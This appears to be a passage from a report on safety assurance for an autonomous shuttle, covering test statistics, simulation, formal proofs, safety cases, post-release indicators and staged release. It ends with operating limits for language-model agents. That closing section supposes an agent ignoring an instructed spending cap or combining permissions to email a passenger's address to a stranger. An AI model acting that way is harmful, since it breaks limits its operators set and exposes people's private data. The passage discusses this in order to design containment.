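The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same. If the fleet of 1,000 vehicles received new software every four weeks, each version would run for 336,000 hours. With no deaths, this would show a death rate below about one in 110,000 hours, a limit about 90 times the EU figure.

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, partly because splitting them would make each comparison less certain. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service so far, but it could hide a dangerous update. Suppose a new version drives three million miles in its first week. At Waymo's usual rate it would average two injury crashes, or four if it were twice as dangerous. But a version no worse than usual would have four or more in about one week out of seven, so the company could not tell from this count alone whether the new version was more dangerous.

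New roads raise a similar problem. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes.

The results for individual cities are encouraging, but the percentage reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury rate ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles were fairly similar, but its reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates differed. A company that promised a new city "82% fewer injuries" would be assuming that the city's human drivers crash as often as the average in the other five.

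### Scenario tests and how to count coverage

An hour of ordinary driving may contain nothing that tests the shuttle, so engineers can create difficult situations deliberately. Hodge and colleagues describe three levels of detail for these scenarios. A *functional* scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the shuttle in rain". A *logical* scenario gives ranges of values, such as a walking speed of 0.5 to 2.5 m/s. A *concrete* scenario gives exact values that a test team can run.

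The European Commission requires scenarios that cover normal traffic, critical situations and equipment failures. It also sets some pass marks, including one for people who suddenly enter the vehicle's path. Under its formula, a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s with belted passengers must avoid a collision if the person enters its path more than about 0.9 seconds before the vehicle would reach them and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering.

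If the shuttle starts responding as soon as the person becomes visible, it has about 1.6 seconds, or 13 m. It would fail with its normal braking, which needs 20 m, but pass with the 5 m/s² emergency brake, which needs about 10 m. A manufacturer can use different parameters but has to document them and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk.

When a system passes a list of scenarios, assessors still need to know how much the list covers. Ten conditions with four possible values each give about a million combinations, but only 720 pairs of values, such as "heavy rain and dusk". Each test covers 45 pairs at once, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. A company could then truthfully report 100% pair coverage even if its detector failed whenever a grey coat, dusk and rain occurred together. There are 7,680 groups of three values, and covering them all takes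 many more tests.

Another measure, the share of operating hours that the tested conditions represent, can also be misleading. Suppose the tests cover 99.9% of the shuttle's hours, and in the remaining 0.1% it would kill someone once in 1,000 hours. Those hours alone would bring the overall rate to 0.001 × 0.001, or one death in a million hours, ten times the EU figure.

A more useful calculation combines how often a situation occurs with how often the shuttle fails in it. Suppose someone steps out close in front of the shuttle once in 500 hours. The engineers allow this situation a tenth of the EU figure, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, and cautiously count every collision as a death. The shuttle must then fail in no more than five out of a million such encounters. The rule of three applies to encounters as well as hours, so the engineers need 600,000 consecutive successful tests. At ten minutes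 each on a test track, these would take more than 11 years of nonstop testing.

### Simulation

A simulator can run 600,000 tests in a reasonable time, and it can also search for failures. In the system that Hodge and colleagues built, one language model proposes a layout of obstacles, a second criticises it, and a simulator runs the result. The system then either varies the layouts that caused problems or tries something new. This is a good way to find hazards, but it can't produce a failure rate, because the system concentrates on layouts likely to cause problems. If the shuttle failed in 8% of these layouts, it might fail in far fewer than 8% of encounters on its route.

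Simulation can also help assess the risk of fatal crashes, for which there is too little mileage to measure the rate directly. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the sample contained only crashes that humans had caused, so this method would not find new kinds of fatal crashes that driverless cars may cause.

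All these results depend on how well the simulator matches the real world. The UN rules require evidence that the simulator is credible. The European Commission asks for this too, along with the uncertainty of the results and a handbook on the simulation.

If the real shuttle stops in 20.4 m on a track and the simulated one in 19.6 m, the engineers can add the difference to their safety margin. This comparison validates the simulator's brakes but not its images. To validate the images, they need to check whether the detector misses the same people in real rain as in simulated rain.

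A crude simulator can still be useful. Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work in which a low-fidelity simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. Engineers should investigate if the shuttle hits a pedestrian in a crude simulation, but a pass is weak evidence of safety until they have validated the simulator for that kind of scenario.

### What a formal proof covers

A test tries one set of inputs, while a *formal proof* shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input within a stated range. A computer can check each step of the proof. Producing such proofs used to take experts years, so engineers reserved them for small, critical programs.

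In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had the AI model Claude prove properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how they turned existing tests into proofs. Programmers had already "fuzzed" these libraries, which means running them on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether they crash. Claude proved that 239 of the test programs used for this would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

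In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) reports that Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines. Nobody is going to read them, but nobody has to, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes proof-writing an ideal job for a language model, since its mistakes can't get past the checker.

Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files. Years of testing had missed some of these bugs, which supports the earlier researchers' warnings.

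The proofs cover only the chosen test programs, running one task at a time on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may have other bugs. A program can also finish without crashing and give the wrong answer. To rule that out, someone has to specify the right answer. OpenNET reports that Claude's users did this for a compression program in Linux, which they compared with its published standard.

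The shuttle's obstacle detector has no such standard, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The runtime monitor is much better suited to proof. The engineers could prove that, for every speed up to 8 m/s and every distance reading, the monitor never lets a command through when the shuttle is too close to an obstacle to stop. The proof would assume that the reading is accurate to within 1 m and that the brakes achieve 2 m/s². If wet leaves cut the braking to 1.5 m/s², the shuttle could hit the branch even though the proof was still valid. The engineers therefore have to support these assumptions with track tests.

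Proofs that are easy to produce would help most with frequent updates. When the engineers change the monitor, Claude or a similar model could repair the proof and a computer could check it before the new version goes out, whereas a fleet would need years to repeat its mileage. The engineers would then spend more time deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this is already the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the shuttle example shows why they are right. A monitor that perfectly met a specification written only for stationary obstacles could still let the shuttle hit an oncoming cyclist.

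## Building, reviewing and updating the safety case

The shuttle's engineers now have an ODD, a list of hazards, a runtime monitor and many test results. They still have to connect these in a safety case and keep it accurate as the software, the route and the traffic change.

### A small safety case for the shuttle

Engineers often draw safety cases in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles contain *goals*, which are claims. Parallelograms contain *strategies*, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Circles contain *solutions*, GSN's word for evidence. Other shapes hold the context and the assumptions, and arrows lead from each goal down to whatever supports it. Without the shapes, a small case for the shuttle could look like this:

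| Label | Kind | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers on its 6 km route | – |
| C1 | Context | The ODD; "safe enough" means fewer than one death in ten million hours | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue hazard by hazard inside the limits, then argue about leaving them | G1 |
| G2 | Goal | The shuttle stops before it reaches anything solid in its path | S1 |
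| Sn1 | Solution | Wet braking tests, measured delays, rangefinder tests | G2 |
| A1 | Assumption | Staff clear leaves from the hill before the first trip | G2 |
| G3 | Goal | The shuttle keeps out of roadworks and closed lanes | S1 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Tests with lines of cones; records of daily map updates | G3 |
| G4 | Goal | The doors do not trap anyone | S1 |
| Sn3 | Solution | Door tests with coats, sticks and pram wheels | G4 |
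| G5 | Goal | The shuttle detects that it is leaving its limits and stops safely | S1 |
| Sn4 | Solution | Tests at each boundary; a formal proof about the monitor | G5 |
| G6 | Goal | The list of hazards has no serious gaps | S1 |
| Sn5 | Solution | Two separate hazard analyses and a comparison of them | G6 |

A real safety case would divide these goals further. Koopman (2021), who helped to write UL 4600, splits the claim that a system avoids pedestrians into three parts: it detects them, manoeuvres around them, and stops if it can't.

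The labels let a reviewer trace the effect of a weak piece of evidence. If the engineers did all their wet braking tests on new tyres, G2 loses some of its support, and so does G1, but the argument about the doors still holds.

An assumption in GSN needs no evidence under it, so if "the shuttle stays within its limits" were an assumption, the whole case would depend on the weather staying within those limits. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what handles a departure from the environment that a safety case specifies. G5 needs evidence of who or what does this for the shuttle.

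Koopman also criticises the car industry for defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which he takes to mean "not dangerous enough to be recalled". The number in C1 helps a little because a reviewer can check it, but it leaves out injuries, and a full case would need goals for those too.

When a safety case depends on many claims, reviewers need high confidence in each one. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of ten claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

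### What UL 4600 requires

According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the core of UL 4600 is a set of numbered clauses, each with a list of prompts for engineers to consider. The standard marks each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

The prompts remind engineers to consider things they forget because those things are outside the vehicle, such as the data network, the emergency services and maintenance staff. For example, the shuttle's engineers may have tested how it responds to a fire engine but not considered what happens when firefighters cut its network cable. A company can leave out topics that don't apply to its product.

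Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." Underwriters Laboratories explains that the standard also sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. A company could therefore follow it with a risk target a hundred times laxer than the EU figure, so the regulator has to look at the target as well as the certificate.

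ANSI/UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can be an employee of the same company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), by a principal contributor to the standard. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The company doesn't have to show the case to anyone outside it.

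This division of work has a practical advantage, because the development team knows the detector best. But an auditor can confirm that every claim has evidence attached without noticing that the evidence is poor, so the shuttle's company should also pay for an outside technical review, particularly of the detector and the list of hazards.

### York's eight stages

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed procedure. SACE is the whole-system counterpart to AMLAS, York's method for learned components. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the engineers to fill in.

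| Stage | What the shuttle's engineers produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The ODD, and the situations that the shuttle will meet inside it |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The decisions that could hurt someone in those situations |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Rules of behaviour that would prevent the harm |
| 4. Safety requirements | What the detector, brakes and other parts must do |
| 5. Design | Reasons to think that the chosen design can do it |
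| 6. Hazardous failures | Ways in which that design could fail, with protection against each |
| 7. Operation out of context | A plan for leaving the ODD |
| 8. Verification | Evidence that the finished shuttle meets its requirements |

Engineers repeat stages as they learn more. If the design in stage 5 introduces a new hazard, they return to stage 2.

Stage 2 compares the world with the system's model of it. For example, when the shuttle approaches a crossing, a pedestrian may or may not be there, and the shuttle's model may or may not include one. For each combination, the engineers list every decision the shuttle could make and its likely result. If the model wrongly shows a clear crossing and the shuttle carries on, it hits a pedestrian. If the model wrongly shows a pedestrian and the shuttle stops, the van behind may hit it. The engineers then consider what would make the result worse,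 such as a child on the crossing or a wet road.

Stage 7 deserves the most attention because many engineers treat operation outside the ODD as someone else's responsibility. Even a system that works well can leave its ODD. Flash floods arrive without warning, and rain can turn to sleet and then snow with no clear point at which a farm robot that can't work in snow should stop.

The engineers first have to show that the system recognises the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting a tighter limit where sensors are slow or inaccurate. For example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h with gusts of 20 km/h might work to a simple limit of 12 km/h. The engineers also check four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and coming back in. In each, the system might react at the wrong time, make a false detection, or keep its last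 conclusion for too long or not long enough.

If rainfall fluctuates around the shuttle's limit of 7.6 mm per hour, the shuttle could stop and start repeatedly. A sensible rule would be to stop at 7.6 mm per hour and restart only after rainfall has stayed below 5 mm per hour for ten minutes.

The plan also has to cover what happens next. The shuttle should stop by itself and involve the remote operator afterwards, because handing over control while it is moving is risky. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, and at 8 m/s the shuttle covers 280 m in that time. Operators who rarely take control also lose practice, and they tend to get control when conditions are worst.

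SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and covers only the work before release, which leaves two large tasks to others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. For example, a cyclist on the shuttle's route has no say in the figure in C1, which is a good reason to publish that figure.

### Assurance 2.0

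Bloomfield and Rushby, who recommended simple guards for AI components, also developed a stricter way of writing safety cases, called Assurance 2.0. It allows five kinds of step in an argument, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* lists. On the shuttle, they could be:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a claim more specific | "Safe in rain" becomes "stops within 20 m from 8 m/s in rain of up to 7.6 mm per hour" |
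| Substitute an equivalent or more useful claim | "The shuttle stops in time" becomes "the shuttle meets its braking requirements" |
| Divide a claim | One claim about detection, one about delay and one about braking |
| Calculate | 0.5 × 8 + 8²/4 = 20 m |
| Bring in evidence | Records of 200 stops on the wet route |

A *side claim* justifies each step. For example, dividing a claim by hazard requires a side claim that the list of hazards is complete. In the shuttle's safety case, this side claim is G6.

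Engineers also record doubts, called defeaters, in the case itself. For example, someone might attach to G2 the objection that the rangefinder can't detect a hole in the road. The engineers can then add evidence, change the shuttle, or leave the doubt in place and openly accept the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for a point at which no credible new information would overturn the decision. This is a high standard for a learned detector, because a single encounter with an unusual pedestrian can provide such information.

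The method also uses *confirmation measures*, which show how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. One of these, from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true with the probability of seeing it if C is false:

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

The result is 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, and 0 if it is equally likely either way.

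Suppose the claim is that the detector misses at most one person in 1,000, and the evidence is that it found everyone in 300 independent encounters. If it misses exactly one in 1,000, the chance of this result is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74. If it misses one in 100, the chance is about 0.05. The measure is then (0.74 − 0.05)/(0.74 + 0.05), or about 0.88, which is strong support.

Now suppose the evidence is an audit report confirming that the team followed its testing procedure. A team with a good detector might get such a report 95% of the time and a team with a bad one 90% of the time. The measure is about 0.03, so the report is almost no evidence of whether the detector is good.

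The score depends on which miss rates the engineers compare. If they compare one miss in 1,000 with one in 500 instead of one in 100, the same 300 encounters give a score of only about 0.15. The measure is most useful for comparing pieces of evidence and for checking whether a document would look much the same if the shuttle were dangerous.

### A case with 150 branches

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from October 2025, applies Assurance 2.0 to software from Wayve, a British company. A single neural network does all the driving, so engineers can't make separate safety arguments for perception and planning. The researchers, one of whom works at Wayve, instead divide the safety case by the work people did.

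One method for building a safety case starts with three phases: setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. It uses published standards to divide these into 15 activities, and considers five factors from manufacturing for each activity: people, machines, methods, materials and the working environment. Each factor needs one argument that it is suitable and another that its suitability has been measured properly, which makes 15 × 5 × 2 = 150 branches. The researchers keep the entries in spreadsheets and plan a tool that will turn them into diagrams.

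Such a grid makes missing work easy to see. If nobody has considered who checks the test equipment, a cell stays empty. The case study fills in three of the 15 worksheets, which cover the requirements documents and data, the testers, and the monitoring methods.

The entries are weak evidence of safety, though, because the same paperwork could exist for a dangerous car. The testers' CVs support the claim that the testers are suitable, a report on their qualifications supports the CVs, and audit reports support the documents that describe the monitoring methods. The researchers acknowledge that their qualitative measures are not enough for complex evidence and want to develop numerical ones. The published worksheets also have no column for defeaters, although these are central to Assurance 2.0.

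Templates can also lead to copying errors. In the worksheet on testers, the row for running the tests repeats the claim about setting up the test environment. This is harmless in a research paper, but in a safety case with 150 branches it could leave an activity with no argument, and a tired reviewer could easily miss the error.

The shuttle's engineers could use the grid as a checklist for their working methods and organise the argument by hazard, so that a reviewer who wants to know why the shuttle won't hit a child doesn't have to read about staff qualifications first.

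### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Leveson, the inventor of STPA, is a prominent critic of safety cases. Leveson argues that engineers who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe and interpret unclear results in its favour, a tendency known as confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is *unsafe*, as they do in a hazard analysis. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* summarises a later paper by Leveson, which adds that GSN deals more with the structure of an argument than with whether its content is right. Teams sometimes draw a GSN diagram only to document decisions they have already made.

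On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a couple of years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

The review found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved work without reading the reports.

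A reviewer needs independence, time, access and a reason to look for problems. One way to provide that reason is to judge reviewers by the serious defeaters (grounds for doubting the safety case) they find, rather than by how quickly they finish. A company with an autonomous shuttle could give two engineers a month to argue that the shuttle should stay in the depot, and require the project's director to answer their best arguments in writing.

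Defeaters partly address Leveson's objection because they make the search for problems an official part of the safety case. But the team writing the case can still choose doubts that are easy to answer, such as "The brakes may be worn" when a maintenance schedule already covers brake wear. Doubts from outsiders, operators and the people who drive the route every day are likely to be harder to answer.

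Another response is to start the safety argument much earlier. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, write that the car industry often leaves the safety case until the end, when it can only document finished work. If engineers collect evidence first, they tend to build the argument around whatever they have. Loba and colleagues want a first version of the argument at the concept stage and a new one each time the design changes. They borrow three levels of maturity from Tim Kelly, a York researcher: a preliminary case after the requirements, an interim case after the first design and tests, and an operational case before release.

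If the engineers had drafted G2 early, they would have found that a top speed of 10 m/s leaves the shuttle no margin in rain while they could still choose stronger brakes or a longer-range sensor. Once the company had bought five shuttles and printed a timetable for 10 m/s, acting on the same finding would be expensive, and people would look hard for reasons to doubt it.

Loba and colleagues also treat avoiding liability as one of the main reasons for having a safety case. This is realistic, but it brings back the problem Leveson identified, because a company that expects to rely on its safety case in court has a reason to leave doubts out of it. The authority could reduce this pressure by asking for the list of defeaters and treating an empty list as a bad sign.

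### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

The offshore oil industry's estimated 70% fall in expected deaths is encouraging, but it came from the operators' own calculations. Testing safety cases against actual accidents is difficult because major ones are rare. If an industry averages one disaster every ten years and safety cases halve that rate, the chance of a decade with no disasters rises from 37% to 61%. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that safety cases work. Governments also often introduce safety cases at the same time as new inspectors and stricter rules, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

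By contrast, the Nimrod's safety case failed, but it was a bad one and is not evidence against all safety cases. Haddon-Cave still wanted the armed forces to use safety cases, but suggested calling them "risk cases", keeping them short and readable, and having people who knew the aircraft prepare them.

Reviewers' ability to detect bad arguments matters just as much. In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues published a classification of fallacies that drew on real safety arguments, so reasoning mistakes do get into finished cases. A company can measure how well its reviewers find flaws by planting some. Suppose the shuttle's engineers put ten errors into a copy of the case, such as a test result from the wrong software version. If the reviewers find seven of them and 14 real flaws, the engineers can estimate that the reviewers found about 70% of the real flaws and missed another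 six. The number missed is probably higher, because people tend to plant errors that are easy to find.

A safety case for the shuttle is useful because the person who decides whether it may carry passengers can challenge a written argument far more easily than a manager's general confidence. This helps only if that person does challenge the argument.

### Checking the claims after release

UL 4600 uses *safety performance indicators* to check the safety case against how the vehicle performs on the road. By its definition, an indicator "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company can no longer rely on the claim. A measure of ride smoothness, for example, is a safety indicator only if some claim about safety depends on it.

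| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds people at 30 m in rain | Share of people in plain view whom it first detects closer than that | 1 in 1,000 | Limit the speed in rain to 6 m/s |
| The brakes achieve 2 m/s² on wet roads | Deceleration in each full stop | Any result below 2 m/s² | Inspect the shuttle before its next trip |
| The shuttle recognises heavy rain | Time from passing the limit to starting the fallback | 10 seconds | Stop service in all rain |
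| Remote operators check each request | Share of planted unsafe requests that they refuse | Below 99% | Retrain them and reduce the number of requests |

Koopman distinguishes *lagging* measures, such as injuries, from *leading* measures, which can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. All four indicators in the table are leading, and the company can estimate them much faster than a death rate. Suppose each shuttle runs 12 hours a day and passes 60 pedestrians an hour, and it rains 6% of the time. Five shuttles then have about 216 encounters a day in rain. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a late detection would support a late-detection rate below one in 1,000. The shuttles would have that many encounters in about two weeks, whereas checking the EU's figure on deaths would take more than 1,000 years. The encounters aren't fully independent, since the same commuters walk the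 same route in the same coats, so the company should keep counting past 3,000.

The shuttle's log can't provide this count alone, because it has no entry for a person the shuttle never detected. Someone has to check the video or compare the detector's output with the rangefinder's. A company that relied only on the detector's records could report a perfect score even if its shuttle missed a pedestrian every day.

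The operator should reopen the safety case when a threshold is crossed, after any collision or near miss, when a school opens beside the route, or when another company's vehicle fails in a way that the shuttle might too. Waymo's recalls over closed lanes are an example of such a failure. The UN rules will also require manufacturers to report safety-relevant events.

### What a software update invalidates

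If engineers label each piece of evidence with the version of the software tested, they can trace the effects of a change through the safety case. For example, a new version of the detector might be better at finding people under umbrellas but slower, so that the brakes act after 0.7 s instead of 0.5 s.

| Evidence | Still valid? |
|---|---|
| Detection tests in rain | No, because the detector is new |
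| Measured delay | No, because it is now 0.7 s |
| Deceleration on wet roads | Yes, if the brakes and their software are the same |
| Proof about the monitor | Yes, if the monitor and its separate computer are the same |
| Door tests | Yes |
| Hazard list | Check it again, because the new detector may have new weaknesses |

The stopping distance from 8 m/s rises from 20 m to 0.7 × 8 + 16 = 21.6 m. To keep it at 20 m, the engineers have to cut the top speed to about 7.6 m/s, so an improvement to the detector also changes the ODD and the timetable.

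The effects of retraining are harder to trace than those of an ordinary change to a program. If engineers add 5,000 images of umbrellas to the training data, parameters throughout the detector may change, and it may get worse at finding wheelchair users. The engineers therefore have to repeat all the detection tests, including those that seem unrelated to umbrellas.

Experience on the road also loses some of its value when the software is updated, because the rule of three assumes that the software stays the same. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, points out that the calculation is still worth doing because it shows the most a company could claim in ideal conditions. If five shuttles received new software every four weeks, even a record without injuries would support only the claim that the injury rate is below one in 560 hours.

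The company can compare versions sooner by counting events that happen more often. Suppose a shuttle normally has ten uncomfortably late stops per 100 hours. One shuttle runs the new software for 168 hours over two weeks, so the company expects about 17 late stops. If it withdraws the update at 26 or more, it has only about a 1 in 45 chance of withdrawing a version that is no worse than the old one, and about a 92% chance of withdrawing one that causes twice as many late stops. The other four shuttles should keep the old software until the two weeks are over.

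### The public road as a laboratory

This monitoring takes place among people who never agreed to take part. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) examines how the European Commission's regulation on driverless vehicles deals with systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect, and argues that European approval has turned the public road into a continuing experiment.

Eriksson builds on Jenna Burrell's three reasons why algorithms are hard to understand: companies keep them secret, most people lack the training to read them, and even experts struggle to follow how machine learning systems work. Eriksson adds a fourth reason, which is that some behaviour emerges only from interactions in open, physical surroundings. Even an engineer who understood every part of the shuttle couldn't be sure how it would behave in a crowd leaving a football match.

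According to Eriksson, the regulation responds by restricting vehicles to an ODD, testing the behaviour of the whole system through scenarios instead of inspecting how each part works, and relying on road tests and surveillance after release. The last of these removes the clear line between testing a vehicle and using it. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the vehicles are on the road.

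This description is accurate, because no company can collect enough hours of driving before release. Human drivers also learn on public roads, and newly qualified 18-year-olds are fairly risky. But a bad software update can affect a whole fleet overnight, rather than the single car a new driver controls.

The word "experiment" is useful because it suggests which protections are missing. A medical trial limits how many people it exposes, has an independent committee that can stop it, and must report its results. Passengers can choose not to board the shuttle, but pedestrians can't realistically avoid the street and nobody asked for their consent, so they have a stronger claim to these protections.

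Avenoso (2026), in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, argues that Europe's public systems for transparency and investigation have fallen behind the software in cars that drive themselves under a driver's supervision. Avenoso runs ETSC, which campaigns for stricter road safety rules. The article doesn't cover driverless vehicles, but the same gap would matter more for them because no driver is there to notice a mistake.

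*Staged release* limits the experiment's exposure. The shuttle's company could begin with one shuttle at 4 m/s in dry weather, with an attendant who can stop it. It could then remove the attendant, raise the speed, allow operation in rain and finally run all five shuttles. Each step would need a minimum number of hours with every indicator inside its threshold.

Running fewer shuttles reduces the number of people hurt while the company investigates the first injury. Suppose a hidden flaw injures someone once in 1,000 operating hours. The average number of combined operating hours before the first injury is the same for one shuttle as for a thousand. If the investigation then takes two weeks and the shuttles keep running 12 hours a day, one shuttle adds 168 hours and 0.17 expected injuries. Five shuttles add 0.84 expected injuries, and a thousand add 168.

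Small stages also give the company time to use its leading indicators. If the flaw causes 50 late stops for every injury, the first late stop comes after about 20 hours on average, which one shuttle reaches in less than two days. A thousand shuttles would reach 1,000 hours, the average time to the first injury, within the first morning, before anyone had looked at the data.

If the new vehicles are safer than the ones they replace, delaying them can lead to avoidable crashes. For a large fleet with an injury record like Waymo's, a year's delay could mean many such crashes. A few extra months for five shuttles on a 6 km route would forgo very little safety benefit, and may prevent the kind of early accident that closes a service for good.

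The company should write the stages and the conditions for moving between them into the safety case before the first trip. Otherwise, a manager trying to meet a launch date may accept 400 good hours instead of 500. The authority should approve any change to those conditions, and the company should publish the indicators each month, including months when it had to go back a stage.

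## Software agents that have no fixed operating domain

The shuttle does one job on one route, but an *agent* built on a general-purpose language model can do thousands of jobs. The model is a learned component that takes in and produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program, logging in to an account or sending an email, and the agent may work for hours without anyone watching.

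Suppose the shuttle's company has an agent read the council's roadworks notices each night and update the shuttle's map. After a month without trouble, one person asks it to answer passengers' complaints and another asks it to find cheaper tyres. The software hasn't changed, but engineers who tested how it reads roadworks notices know little about how it will choose tyres.

### Which steps survive

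| Step | For a general-purpose agent |
|---|---|
| Choose the rules | Possible, but different tasks may fall under different laws |
| Write the limits | Possible for what the agent can reach, but not as a list of tasks |
| Find the hazards | Possible for one use, but not for the model by itself |
| Enforce the limits | Often easier than on a road |
| Test | Weaker, because nobody knows which tasks to sample |
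| Argue | Possible if the claims are about a particular use |
| Monitor | Possible, because a computer can log every action |
| Investigate | Possible, with the same logs |

Bloomfield and Rushby trace the difficulties to two causes. First, nobody understands a learned model well enough to check its workings against a specification, which is also true of the shuttle's obstacle detector. Second, a general-purpose model is meant for many products, so its developers can't describe its surroundings, requirements or hazards. Whoever builds each product has to describe them.

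The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, because the hazards depend on where the software runs. By the same reasoning, an assessor could not certify a language model as safe, but could at most certify one agent for one task, such as updating a shuttle's map.

### Operating limits for an agent

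Limits for the map agent could look like this:

| Kind of limit | Limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | It can close a road on the map but not reopen one | It closes the whole route by mistake |
| Data | Council notices and the map, but no passenger records | A notice gives the wrong date |
| Tools | A document reader and the map editor, but no email | The map editor has a feature nobody knew about |
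| Spending | €5 a night | It spends the €5 on something useless |
| Time | 30 minutes and 200 actions | It stops halfway through a long list of closures |

The permission to edit the map matters most, because a wrongly reopened road could send the shuttle into a trench. If the agent can only add closures, its worst mistake on the map is to miss a closure or cause a service to be cancelled. Staff then have to reopen roads themselves, which takes a few minutes a week. The operator still needs to check the route each morning, in case the agent has missed a notice.

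These limits are only as strong as whatever enforces them. An instruction to spend no more than €5 depends on the model complying, just as Tesla's instructions depend on drivers, while a prepaid account containing €5 enforces the limit whatever the model does. Enforcement can be more thorough for software agents than for the shuttle, because a computer can check every request to open a file, whereas heavy rain may fall between two gauges and go undetected.

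Permissions that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read complaints and send email can send a passenger's address to a stranger. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so engineers should grant few permissions and check the dangerous combinations first.

Time limits reduce risk as well as saving money. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour has about a 2% chance of causing such harm in one hour and about a 15% chance in eight hours.

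However, a list of permissions is not really an ODD, because it shows only what an agent can reach, while an ODD describes where a vehicle works well. The map agent could stay within all its permissions and still misread every notice.

### Trusting the model or building around it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two ways of making an AI system safe. In the trustworthiness approach, engineers try to make the model itself safe through training, testing and built-in restrictions, and they count the results as evidence. In the dependability approach, they assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and surround it with simpler parts that keep the whole system safe, as in the Simplex architecture. Many designs lie between the two, depending on how much the safety case relies on the model behaving well.

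Bloomfield and Rushby favour dependability, partly because a restriction inside the model relies on the model's own understanding of the world. If the agent mistakes the shuttle's live map for a practice copy, that restriction fails too, but a separate program that checks the file's location is unaffected.

They also doubt that developers can remove serious faults by waiting for them to appear, and borrow an example from Koopman. In it, one agent has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million tasks, and another has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both agents go badly wrong about once in a million tasks. After a billion tasks, engineers will have seen practically all of the first agent's faults and can fix them. They will have seen only about 1% of the second agent's faults, and fixing those would hardly change its failure rate.

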